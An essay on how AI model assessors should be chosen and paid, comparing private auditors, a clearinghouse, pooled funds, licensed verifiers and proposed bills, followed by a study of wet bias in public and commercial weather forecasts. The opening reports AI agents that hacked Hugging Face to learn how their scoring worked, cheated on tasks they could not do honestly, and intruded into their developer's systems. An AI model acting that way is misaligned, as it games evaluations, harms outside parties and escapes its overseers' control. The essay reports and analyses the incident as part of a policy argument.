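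About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had earlier reported that they were trying to steal solutions. The outsiders therefore changed the explanation of the attack, which matters for preventing another.

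OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the company's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate, or how the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, an intrusion that continued after the agreed period ended on July 13. They also could not test the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had made inaccessible. For events before and after the attack, readers must rely on OpenAI's own report, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as the full account. METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

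The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cases METR marked. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits it worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected its judgement when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. The admission shows that an assessor can feel pressure from a developer even when the developer doesn't pay it.

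A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the access that US crash investigators get, by law if necessary. A law could give such access to a private assessor as easily as to a public one. The UK institute also needs developers' consent, so public ownership alone would not have widened the inquiry.

### When reputation keeps an assessor honest

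Supporters of private assessors expect them to be honest because they need to protect their reputations. An assessor's report is worth buying only if other people believe it. If a model causes serious harm after an assessor has approved it, customers may stop trusting that assessor's verdicts, and developers will then have no reason to pay for them. An assessor that thinks ahead will therefore report a flaw even if this annoys a client.

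A simple calculation shows when this threat is strong enough. Suppose an assessor cares only about income, and one developer supplies a share s of it. If the assessor reports a serious flaw in that developer's model, it loses the client and keeps 1 − s of its income. If it hides the flaw, somebody exposes it with probability q, and it then loses everything. On average it keeps 1 − q. Honesty pays if

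1 − s > 1 − q, or q > s

The chance of exposure must be above 5% to keep an assessor with twenty equal clients honest, and above 33% if it has only three. Few companies develop the most advanced models, and only four took part in METR's 2026 study of whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees, and they concede that staying within such a limit may be difficult in AI. An assessor would need at least seven equal clients to meet even the 15% limit.

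The calculation also assumes that exposure is immediate. If the assessor values each year's income 10% less than the previous year's, ruin in ten years costs it only about a third as much as ruin today. A 30% chance of exposure in ten years then deters it no more than a 10% chance of immediate exposure would. This is a serious weakness where the harm is rare, because a bad assessment may go unnoticed for years or forever.

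Reputation works worst as a check on assessors when their customers want a favourable verdict. An assessor exposed as lenient may then lose little business, since developers who want leniency will seek it out, while an assessor known to be strict drives them away. The public would prefer the strict assessor but does not get to choose who does the assessment. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

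A nonprofit faces the same calculation, except that it risks losing access instead of income. If METR angered one of the four companies in its study, it could lose a quarter of its access, which no donor could replace.

### Insurers as buyers

An insurer might be a better buyer of assessments because it loses money when an assessment is wrong. Suppose a developer wants cover against a £100 million loss that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Ignoring overheads, the fair premium is £2 million. If the assessor puts the risk at 1%, the insurer will charge £1 million and lose £1 million a year on average. If the assessor puts it at 4%, the insurer will ask for £4 million and lose the customer to a rival. The insurer therefore has reason to hire the most accurate assessor it can find.

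Brundage and colleagues see both AI developers and the businesses that build products on their models as customers for audits. An insurer could offer these businesses better terms if they chose an audited model. The AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of the paper's authors, has already proposed a standard that would work similarly.

The weakness is that an insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. If a policy covers up to £500 million and a disaster costs £50 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the damage. It will want good estimates of common, moderate losses but has little reason to pay for a careful study of the catastrophes that worry governments most. It may also keep a good study private, since rivals could use it to set their prices.

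Insurers also have little experience to draw on when pricing AI risks, and some exclude those risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Without a requirement of this kind, a developer that expects a bad assessment can go uninsured.

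## The case for private assessors chosen and paid through a public body

Some reformers would leave the testing to private assessors but give a public or independent body the power to choose, pay or discipline them. They think an assessor's honesty depends much more on who hires it and who can punish it for bad work than on who owns it.

American developers currently control most of this themselves. On December 3, 2026, the White House published commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules, partly to stop careless auditors from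 undercutting careful ones. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but the worry is reasonable where buyers can see an auditor's price more easily than its quality.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, proposes that developers should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions would rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator could still hope for more work from the same developer.

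### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that the US Congress create a clearinghouse to stand between developers and auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors that applied and met minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to fund the accredited auditors. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the auditor.

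An auditor would then have no contract with a developer to lose by angering it. A new firm could also get work without first winning over one of the few large developers, which matters because the proposal aims to bring more auditors into the market.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this approach to a government agency that does the testing itself, because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' expertise and independence. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. In *Slaughter*, it ruled on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect agencies to come under more partisan influence, and want Congress to preserve a role for agencies in overseeing private assessors.

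This argument is stronger for expertise than for independence. Private auditors would keep their staff and methods when an administration changed. But the clearinghouse would be under government oversight, so a president who could pressure an agency could probably pressure the clearinghouse too. Through it, the president could probably also pressure every auditor that needed accreditation.

### A pooled fund

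A fund could separate developers from assessors without a new law. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05%. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Donors could also contribute, and the fund would select and pay the assessors.

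The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set eligibility rules, such as a record of finding weaknesses in models and good internal security, and would move assessors to a different developer after a fixed period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

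If six companies paid these amounts, the fund would receive $60 million to $300 million, compared with the UK institute's annual budget of about $88 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so the fund could pay for dozens. It would run out of qualified people to do the audits long before it ran out of money.

The fund would not strictly be a public body, and that is its main weakness. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's choice of assessors can threaten to stop paying. If the fund had six equal contributors, losing one would cost it a sixth of its contributions, the same share that an assessor with six equal clients would lose if one left. The fund would therefore face the pressure it was meant to remove, although a large organisation with reserves could resist it better than a small assessor. A compulsory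 levy would solve the problem, but only a government can impose one.

### Licensed verifiers

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The US center would license "independent verification organizations" under the draft, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. Each large developer would have to hire one to check that its safety framework was good enough and that it followed the framework. The center could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

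The draft authorised $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from verifiers and large developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, so licensing would have required a much larger organisation.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower successor, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would give the licensing power to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would require verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own framework.

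To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests, staff and methods. A developer would then hire it and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before the government saw them. OpenAI, by contrast, could remove non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

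The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary could review redactions that officials thought too broad. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

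Fathom, a nonprofit that has written model legislation of this kind, praises the bill for letting licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods instead of writing one method into law. But developers would still choose their verifiers, and nothing in the bill's section on verification stops them from replacing a strict one with a more lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects mainly that developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead.

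The bill relies on discipline to counter this temptation. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings.

A verifier that cares only about income and has five equal clients gains from honesty only if the chance that a hidden flaw will be exposed is above 20%. Having a second verifier repeat one assessment in four would be enough if it always caught hidden flaws, because the chance of exposure would then be at least 25%. For a verifier with only two clients, the chance would have to be above 50%. Some verifiers could realistically have that few, because several would have to share only about five leading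 developers. The bill permits repeat assessments but does not require them, nor does it require a different verifier to carry them out.

The bill also removes most of the discipline that lawsuits would impose. If a model caused a catastrophe, people could sue its licensed verifier only over deaths or serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. Firms might refuse to do the work without some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But this protection leaves the threat of losing the licence as nearly the only pressure on verifiers to be careful.

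Some state proposals would also give developers legal protection. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. A failed California bill would have let developers earn protection from liability. Such benefits encourage developers to take part, but they also make a favourable verdict more valuable, which increases the pressure on the verifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

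### Evaluators without a licence

A draft bill by Anthropic would regulate evaluators without licensing them. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026, after the company had circulated it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

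However, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, evaluators could certify their own fitness, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This seems likely, since a developer could satisfy the law with any registered evaluator.

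Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the company's ideas into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's. But evaluators would be checking these matters too, so stronger duties for developers would not make up for weak evaluators.

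### The accounting oversight board

Supporters of public oversight often point to financial auditing. Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on it to argue for compulsory AI audits by professionals who follow established standards under government oversight. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of listed companies.

Congress created the board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Until then, American accounting firms had largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Koivula and Tlaie say Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

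The board is a nonprofit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its five members and approves its budget. Firms must register with the board before they audit a listed company. Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose some of the firm's audits, read the working papers, question the auditors and decide whether the evidence supported the audit opinion. The board publishes the failures they find without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of a firm's general quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can also fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies.

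Listed companies and securities brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, but the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The 2002 law gave the choice to a committee of independent directors instead of managers, and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The board is a precedent for a public body disciplining private auditors, but not for one assigning or paying them. The clearinghouse would go considerably further than the board, while the FRONTIER Act is closer to the existing arrangement.

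The board reported at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, in 34% of the audits it inspected in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the share fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so these figures do not show how common deficiencies are across all audits. A deficiency also does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

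The figures suggest that more than twenty years of inspections have not made careful work routine, but the public knows about these failures because the board looked for them and published the results. Nobody publishes similar figures for assessors of AI models, whose work may be no better.

The board is also politically weaker than its legal form suggests. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on the SEC's power to remove the board's members. The SEC replaced the whole board in 2017 under Jay Clayton, who now chairs the White House task force that negotiated the AI developers' deadlines. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, and the next one, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new head. All three changes came within a year of a new president taking office. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's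 parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill.

### Objections and replies

If developers can choose whether to pay for assessment, the scheme may attract those that least need it. Suppose membership costs $5 million, a favourable report brings $20 million in extra profit and a bad one costs $50 million. A developer that cares only about money will join if it thinks its chance of a bad report is below about 21%. The riskiest developers will stay out, and the public will see good reports from companies that already expected to get them.

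The simplest reply is to make the fee compulsory, as it is for listed companies. Large customers could also put pressure on developers by buying only from members. If a government did this and a developer would lose $30 million by refusing to join, the cut-off would rise to about 64%. That would bring in most developers, but a company that sold little to governments or expected to fail the assessment badly might still refuse.

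Capture of the accreditor is harder to prevent, because the people who understand auditing best usually come from audit firms and may return to them. KPMG, for example, hired some of the accounting board's former staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board's inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct. An AI accreditor would recruit from a much smaller pool of people. Waiting periods before staff move between the accreditor and the firms it accredits would help, but they would also make the jobs less attractive to scarce experts.

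An accreditor also needs standards to enforce. Accountants largely agree on what counts as enough evidence that a company owns a factory, but AI assessors have no agreed tests. Early on, an accreditor could fairly punish assessors for missing records, undisclosed conflicts of interest and failure to follow a promised method, but it would have less basis for punishing them for using what turned out to be the wrong test.

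Random assignment could waste rare expertise. If only three of twelve accredited firms can test for biological weapons risks, a draw from all twelve will pick an unsuitable one three times in four. The NTIA, an American government agency, was already reporting concerns in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) that there were too few people to evaluate AI systems. A clearinghouse could remain neutral and still account for skills by drawing at random from the three qualified firms, or by assigning a lead auditor and letting it hire specialists, as the FRONTIER Act allows verifiers to do. With a pool of three, however, a developer could guess who might assess it and offer all three other work.

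Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, doubts the case for building a private industry to serve roughly five leading developers, and argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent. It would also avoid the cost of licensing and supervising several private firms. But the public would then have only one assessor, and if ministers silenced it, no other would have the same access.

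A public body that assigns auditors can also come under pressure, as the history of the accounting board suggests. The choice of assessor is already political in AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk. An administration that disliked the movement could write accreditation rules that excluded these evaluators, however good their work was.

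A small change to the earlier calculation shows when a public assigner would be an improvement. Suppose all of an assessor's income comes through the assigner, and a developer that complains about a harsh report has a chance r of getting the assessor struck off. An assessor that is struck off loses all its income, so it can expect to earn more by reporting honestly if the chance of a dishonest report being exposed is greater than r. When assessors are paid directly by developers, the threshold is about 17% for an assessor with six equal clients. A public assigner is therefore an improvement if complaints succeed less than about 17% of the time, but makes matters worse if developers or ministers can have an assessor removed more easily than that.

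Fixed terms, written reasons for every removal and a right of appeal would keep r low. A public lottery would also make it hard to steer a case to a particular assessor, although officials could still influence who was eligible for the draw. None of these designs for AI has a track record yet. The best evidence that the way assessors are assigned and paid affects their honesty comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

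The table compares the designs, with the accounting board as a reference point.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays it | Who can dismiss it | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through a fee | Clearinghouse, through accreditation and assignment | Not part of the four main recommendations |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Fund, from developers and donors | Fund, which also rotates assessors | Not specified |
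| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | Developer; US center can revoke the licence | Verifier reports to the US center |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | Developer; Under Secretary can revoke the licence | Developer, with redactions that the Under Secretary can review |
| Leaked Anthropic bill | Developer, from registered evaluators | Developer, whatever the result | Developer | Evaluator reports imminent risks to the Commerce Department |
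| Accounting oversight board | Independent directors of the audited company | Audited company | Audited company; board can bar the audit firm | Company publishes the audit opinion; board publishes inspection findings |

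## Whether public weather services are less biased than commercial forecasters

Weather forecasting is a fairer test of public ownership than AI is, because public and commercial forecasters predict the same rain and anybody can see a day later who was right. In a comparison of 12.8 million forecasts, the US National Weather Service was more skilful than The Weather Channel, its best-known commercial rival, but its average error was usually larger because it understated rain. This evidence only partly supports the popular view that the National Weather Service gives its honest estimate while commercial forecasters overstate the chance of rain to please their audiences.

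### The wet bias

Nate Silver, a statistician known for forecasting US elections, popularised the claim in a 2012 magazine article, which Curry (2012) quotes at length in *The weatherman is not a moron*. Silver wrote that for years, when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Forecasters call this a "wet bias". Silver attributed it to the audience, which enjoys unexpected sunshine but blames the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, said that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". Silver also called the bias "deliberate" and attributed it to "economic incentives", according to *Is “wet bias” a bad thing?*, a blog post on The Waiter's Pad.

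A small example shows how unequal blame could produce this bias. Suppose the true chance of rain is 5% and a television station states a probability q. If it rains, the station gets 5,000 × (1 − q)² complaints. If it stays dry, it gets 1,000 × q². Viewers therefore resent surprise rain five times as much as equally surprising sunshine, and the station can expect

complaints = 0.05 × 5,000(1 − q)² + 0.95 × 1,000q²

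The station can expect 228 complaints if it states the true probability of 5%, but 198 if it states 20%. Expected complaints are lowest when it states about 21%, so a five-to-one difference in blame is enough to make the station state Silver's 20% when the true probability is 5%.

This helps the station but not its viewers. If carrying an umbrella is a tenth as bad as getting soaked, it makes sense to take one when the chance of rain is above 10%. A viewer who hears 20% when the true chance is 5% will carry an umbrella needlessly. Other people have different thresholds, so an unbiased probability is more useful to them than one that includes the forecaster's own safety margin.

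The example also implies that the bias should appear at high probabilities as well as low ones, a prediction that data can test. With the same difference in blame, a station that believed the chance of rain was 60% would state 88%.

### The Weather Channel from 2004 to 2006

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) tested 14 months of the channel's forecasts. Nobody archived these forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied them from the channel's website every day. They compared 169,163 forecasts with hourly rain measurements from nearby weather stations in 42 places. They dropped eight of the original 50 places because the nearest station was too far away or at too different an elevation.

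The results confirm Silver's best-known figure. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, its most common same-day forecast, it rained 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2% and the actual frequency was 18.0%, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. From April to September the gap was 8.6 points. The channel overstated the chance of rain at every range from the same day to nine days ahead, except at seven days.

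But the channel's near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. A station that received the complaints in the example would have inflated those too. Silver's explanation could still be right if viewers care mainly about whether the forecast mentioned rain at all, because the channel would then need to inflate only the low probabilities.

Bickel and Kim, who worked with Rose to understand the channel's methods, suggest a technical cause. The channel's meteorologists set the probabilities indirectly, by editing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then changed the probabilities as little as the new description allowed. The software counted anything up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated all those probabilities as nearly the same. The bias may have begun as an accident. Commercial pressure could still explain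 why it lasted, since a company whose viewers complained about false alarms would have had more reason to fix the software.

There is better evidence that the channel shaped its forecasts for its audience by avoiding forecasts of a 50% chance of rain. Of 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 95 gave 50% and 4,082 gave 60%. Bickel and colleagues later reported that this was intentional, because the channel thought viewers would take 50% to mean that it didn't know. But a 50% forecast is informative in places where it rains on about a fifth of days, and avoiding it made the channel's forecasts less accurate.

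Bickel and Kim did not collect public forecasts for the same period, so their study could not show whether a public forecaster would have done better.

### The comparison of 12.8 million forecasts

The later study by Bickel and colleagues did include the National Weather Service. From November 2008 to October 2010, they collected forecasts at 6 p.m. Eastern time each day from the websites of the Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, a company that sells forecasts to other businesses. They checked these against measurements from 734 stations across the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii. The table gives results for the three days on which they could compare all three forecasters. A positive mean error means the forecaster overstated rain.

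| Season and days ahead | Weather Service: skill | Weather Channel: skill | CustomWeather: skill | Weather Service: mean error | Weather Channel: mean error | CustomWeather: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, 1 | 0.469 | 0.420 | 0.438 | −0.017 | +0.032 | −0.030 |
| Cool, 2 | 0.409 | 0.369 | 0.405 | −0.031 | +0.015 | −0.007 |
| Cool, 3 | 0.329 | 0.269 | 0.345 | −0.050 | −0.020 | −0.008 |
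| Warm, 1 | 0.358 | 0.330 | 0.312 | −0.030 | +0.006 | −0.064 |
| Warm, 2 | 0.295 | 0.278 | 0.295 | −0.045 | −0.002 | −0.015 |
| Warm, 3 | 0.223 | 0.199 | 0.255 | −0.060 | −0.026 | −0.017 |

A reader can recompute these skill scores from the study's figures. In the cool season it rained in 21.6% of the periods that The Weather Channel forecast one day ahead. Always stating 21.6% would have earned a Brier score of 0.216 × 0.784 = 0.169. The channel's own score was 0.098, so its skill was

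1 − 0.098 ÷ 0.169 = 0.420

The Weather Service was more skilful than the channel in all six rows. Bickel and colleagues also split the results among nine regions, and the channel was more skilful in three of the resulting 54 comparisons. They concluded that the channel's forecasts added no skill to the public forecasts.

By mean error, however, the public Weather Service was more biased than the channel, and it understated rain. The channel had the smaller mean error in five of the six rows. Its wet bias almost vanished in the warm season, when its one-day error was +0.006 against −0.030 for the Weather Service. The most biased forecast in the study, at −0.064, came from CustomWeather, which is also commercial but understated rain. So the private forecasters did not share a bias that commercial pressure could explain.

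The channel still made some large errors that don't show up in these averages. When it gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day in the warm season, it rained 84% of the time. Most of the Weather Service's probabilities also failed the study's test of calibration, but that test is strict. For example, a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain 20,000 times fails if it rains less than about 39% or more than about 41% of the time.

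The commercial forecasters did worst at long range. The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead had negative skill, as did CustomWeather's from seven days onwards, meaning that a customer would have done better by assuming the usual chance of rain. The Weather Service's page stopped at four days, and in some regions it usually left out the probability for the fourth. CustomWeather's founder told the researchers that the company's long-range method needed improvement. A public body with no product to sell had less reason than either company to publish forecasts this poor.

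### How far the comparison can be trusted

The Weather Service's dry bias may come partly from its website. The site did not display a 0% chance of rain and usually did not display 10% either, so the researchers counted a blank as zero. If half of the one-day warm-season forecasts were blank and the forecasters' real estimates for those days averaged 5%, counting the blanks as zero would lower the average forecast by 0.025, which is most of the measured error of −0.030.

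In that case, the forecasters would not be at fault but the service would, because the public sees the website and most people would take a blank to mean no rain. Blanks also do not obviously explain why the error doubled between the one-day and three-day forecasts.

The forecasts also covered different hours. The Weather Channel's covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time everywhere. The Weather Service's covered the same hours in the east, but began at 4 a.m. on the Pacific coast. Its one-day forecast there had a lead time of 13 hours, compared with 16 for the channel's, which made the channel's task harder. But the two tasks were identical in the Northeast, and the channel's skill there was 11% to 25% lower in the cool season and 1% to 23% lower in the warm season. Two of the three regional comparisons in which the channel did better were in the West, where its disadvantage was greatest.

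CustomWeather had the highest skill three days ahead in both seasons, but its forecasts covered 24 hours, which makes timing easier, and the skill score does not correct for this. If a storm arrives at 9 p.m. instead of 5 p.m., a 24-hour forecast is still right, while a daytime forecast is wrong. Bickel and colleagues therefore warn that CustomWeather might not have matched the Weather Service on 12-hour forecasts.

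### Who is more accurate now

Later rankings favour the commercial forecasters. *How Does the National Weather Service Predictions Compare to the Best Commercial* (Mass, 2024) reports 2023 results from a website that scores forecasts one to three days ahead. A private forecaster came first in every city Mass listed, usually The Weather Channel and occasionally Microsoft. The National Weather Service trailed the winner by 1.6 to 11.5 percentage points. Mass, an atmospheric scientist, thinks private firms use better statistical methods and more sources of data.

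A reader of Mass's blog objected that the best of many private forecasters will beat any single rival partly by luck. That is correct, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 8.7 points in Seattle over a whole year. The reader's other objection, about how the website ForecastAdvisor scores forecasts, matters more here. ForecastAdvisor counts how often a forecaster gets the temperature within 3°F and how often it is right about rain or snow. This is a poor test of bias in probabilities, since forecasts of 5% and 20% would presumably both count as dry, and The Weather Channel could score highest with or without a wet bias.

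ForecastAdvisor's parent, ForecastWatch, also publishes a much larger ranking. ForecastWatch's *NEW REPORT* describes a study of more than 600 million forecasts made between 2021 and 2024 by 25 providers, using 84 measures of accuracy. The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel's website and app, came first. In its press release, The Weather Company (2025) claims that it is almost four times as likely as its closest rival to give the most accurate forecast. The company discloses in a footnote that it commissioned the report, but ForecastWatch's announcement does not mention this.

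The headline figure counts first places, so it does not measure how much better the winner was. A forecaster whose errors were 1% smaller than everyone else's on all 84 measures would take every first place. The overall ranking also excludes any provider that does not forecast up to 14 days ahead. The Weather Company's press release quotes the report as ranking the company first in every region, but the company's *All forecasts are not created equal* (2025) claims first place in seven of eight regions.

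Another commenter on Mass's blog pointed out that ForecastWatch's owner, Eric Floehr, has named The Weather Company, AccuWeather and Foreca as clients. ForecastWatch openly sells to the companies it ranks. Its *NEW REPORT* (2025), about a different study, offers forecast providers reports on how they "stack up against the competition". Several providers have advertised favorable results. Foreca cites that study to call itself Europe's best forecaster of rain, and a case study promoting AccuWeather cites a third ForecastWatch study as proof of the company's "superior accuracy".

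None of this shows that ForecastWatch falsifies its scores. Floehr also co-wrote the 2011 study, which found The Weather Channel less skilful than the Weather Service. ForecastWatch says its 2026 awards use a scale fixed in advance from years of past results, which would stop it from raising everybody's marks to please its clients. The more likely problem is selection, because a client can commission a comparison using the regions, measures and time ranges that suit it and keep quiet about the others.

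### How outsiders can check a public forecaster

The Weather Service's predecessor began publishing rain probabilities in 1965. Ruth and Huntemann, who worked for the service, quote the original aim of informing the public about "the expected error or the uncertainty" in forecasts. The service now also publishes its own results in the Weather Prediction Center's *WPC Verification*, which gives Brier scores for the center's rain probabilities and compares its forecasters with the computer models they consult. Some of the center's records of rainfall forecasts go back to 1961.

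The National Hurricane Center, a branch of the Weather Service, publishes a yearly report on its own accuracy that includes its failures. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that in 2025 the center missed both of the Atlantic targets set under a federal law on government performance. Its forecasts of a storm's position two days ahead were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, against a target of 52. Its forecasts of wind speed were off by 13.7 knots, against a target of 10. The center also reports that a Google DeepMind model slightly outperformed it at predicting Atlantic storms' positions up to three days ahead. When the center gave an area of disturbed weather a 10% to 30% chance of becoming a tropical cyclone within a week, cyclones formed more often than that.

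An employee would find it hard to flatter the center in this report because outsiders have the same data. The government publishes the forecasts and the measurements for free. Bickel and his colleagues used government rain measurements to show the errors of both public and commercial forecasters. But they had to save the forecasts themselves, so even in weather forecasting someone has to start keeping records before the event.

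Even without customers, a forecaster can be tempted to sound more certain than it is, and publishing results has not always prevented this. In April 1997 the Weather Service predicted that the Red River would rise to 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. Judging by the service's past errors, there was about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees, but it gave the public only the 49-foot figure. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes. According to Silver's account, quoted by Curry, the forecasters later said they had feared that people would lose confidence in a forecast that admitted uncertainty. The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain for much the same reason.

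Public and private forecasters are also hard to compare because private forecasts are partly made from free public data and forecasts. The Weather Company says its system draws on more than 100 forecast models, including those of the National Weather Service and the UK's Met Office. *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services* (Olson, 2014) found The Weather Channel slightly more accurate than the Weather Service, which Olson thought unsurprising because the channel could start from the service's forecasts and data. A private forecaster that improves on a public forecast adds value, but its success does not show how well it would do without the public service.

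### Common tests for AI weather models

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), from the UN's weather agency, the WMO, explains that developers often train AI weather models on the same scores that others later use to judge them. A model may then learn to score well in ways that make its forecasts worse. Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others lead to forecasts of too much rain.

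Suppose 20 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two towns, and each is equally likely to get it. A model that picks one town has an even chance of being exactly right or being wrong by 20 millimetres in both towns, so its expected squared error is half of 20² + 20², or 400. A model that forecasts 10 millimetres for both towns has a squared error of 10² + 10², or 200. Training on squared error therefore favours the second model, even though moderate rain in both towns never happens.

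At a workshop in October 2025, more than 200 experts discussed how to evaluate AI forecasts before weather services rely on them. A research group has since drawn up a plan to test AI and traditional models on the same global data. The group will check whether forecasts obey the laws of physics and how they handle extreme events, as well as their average scores. It also aims to keep training data out of the tests.

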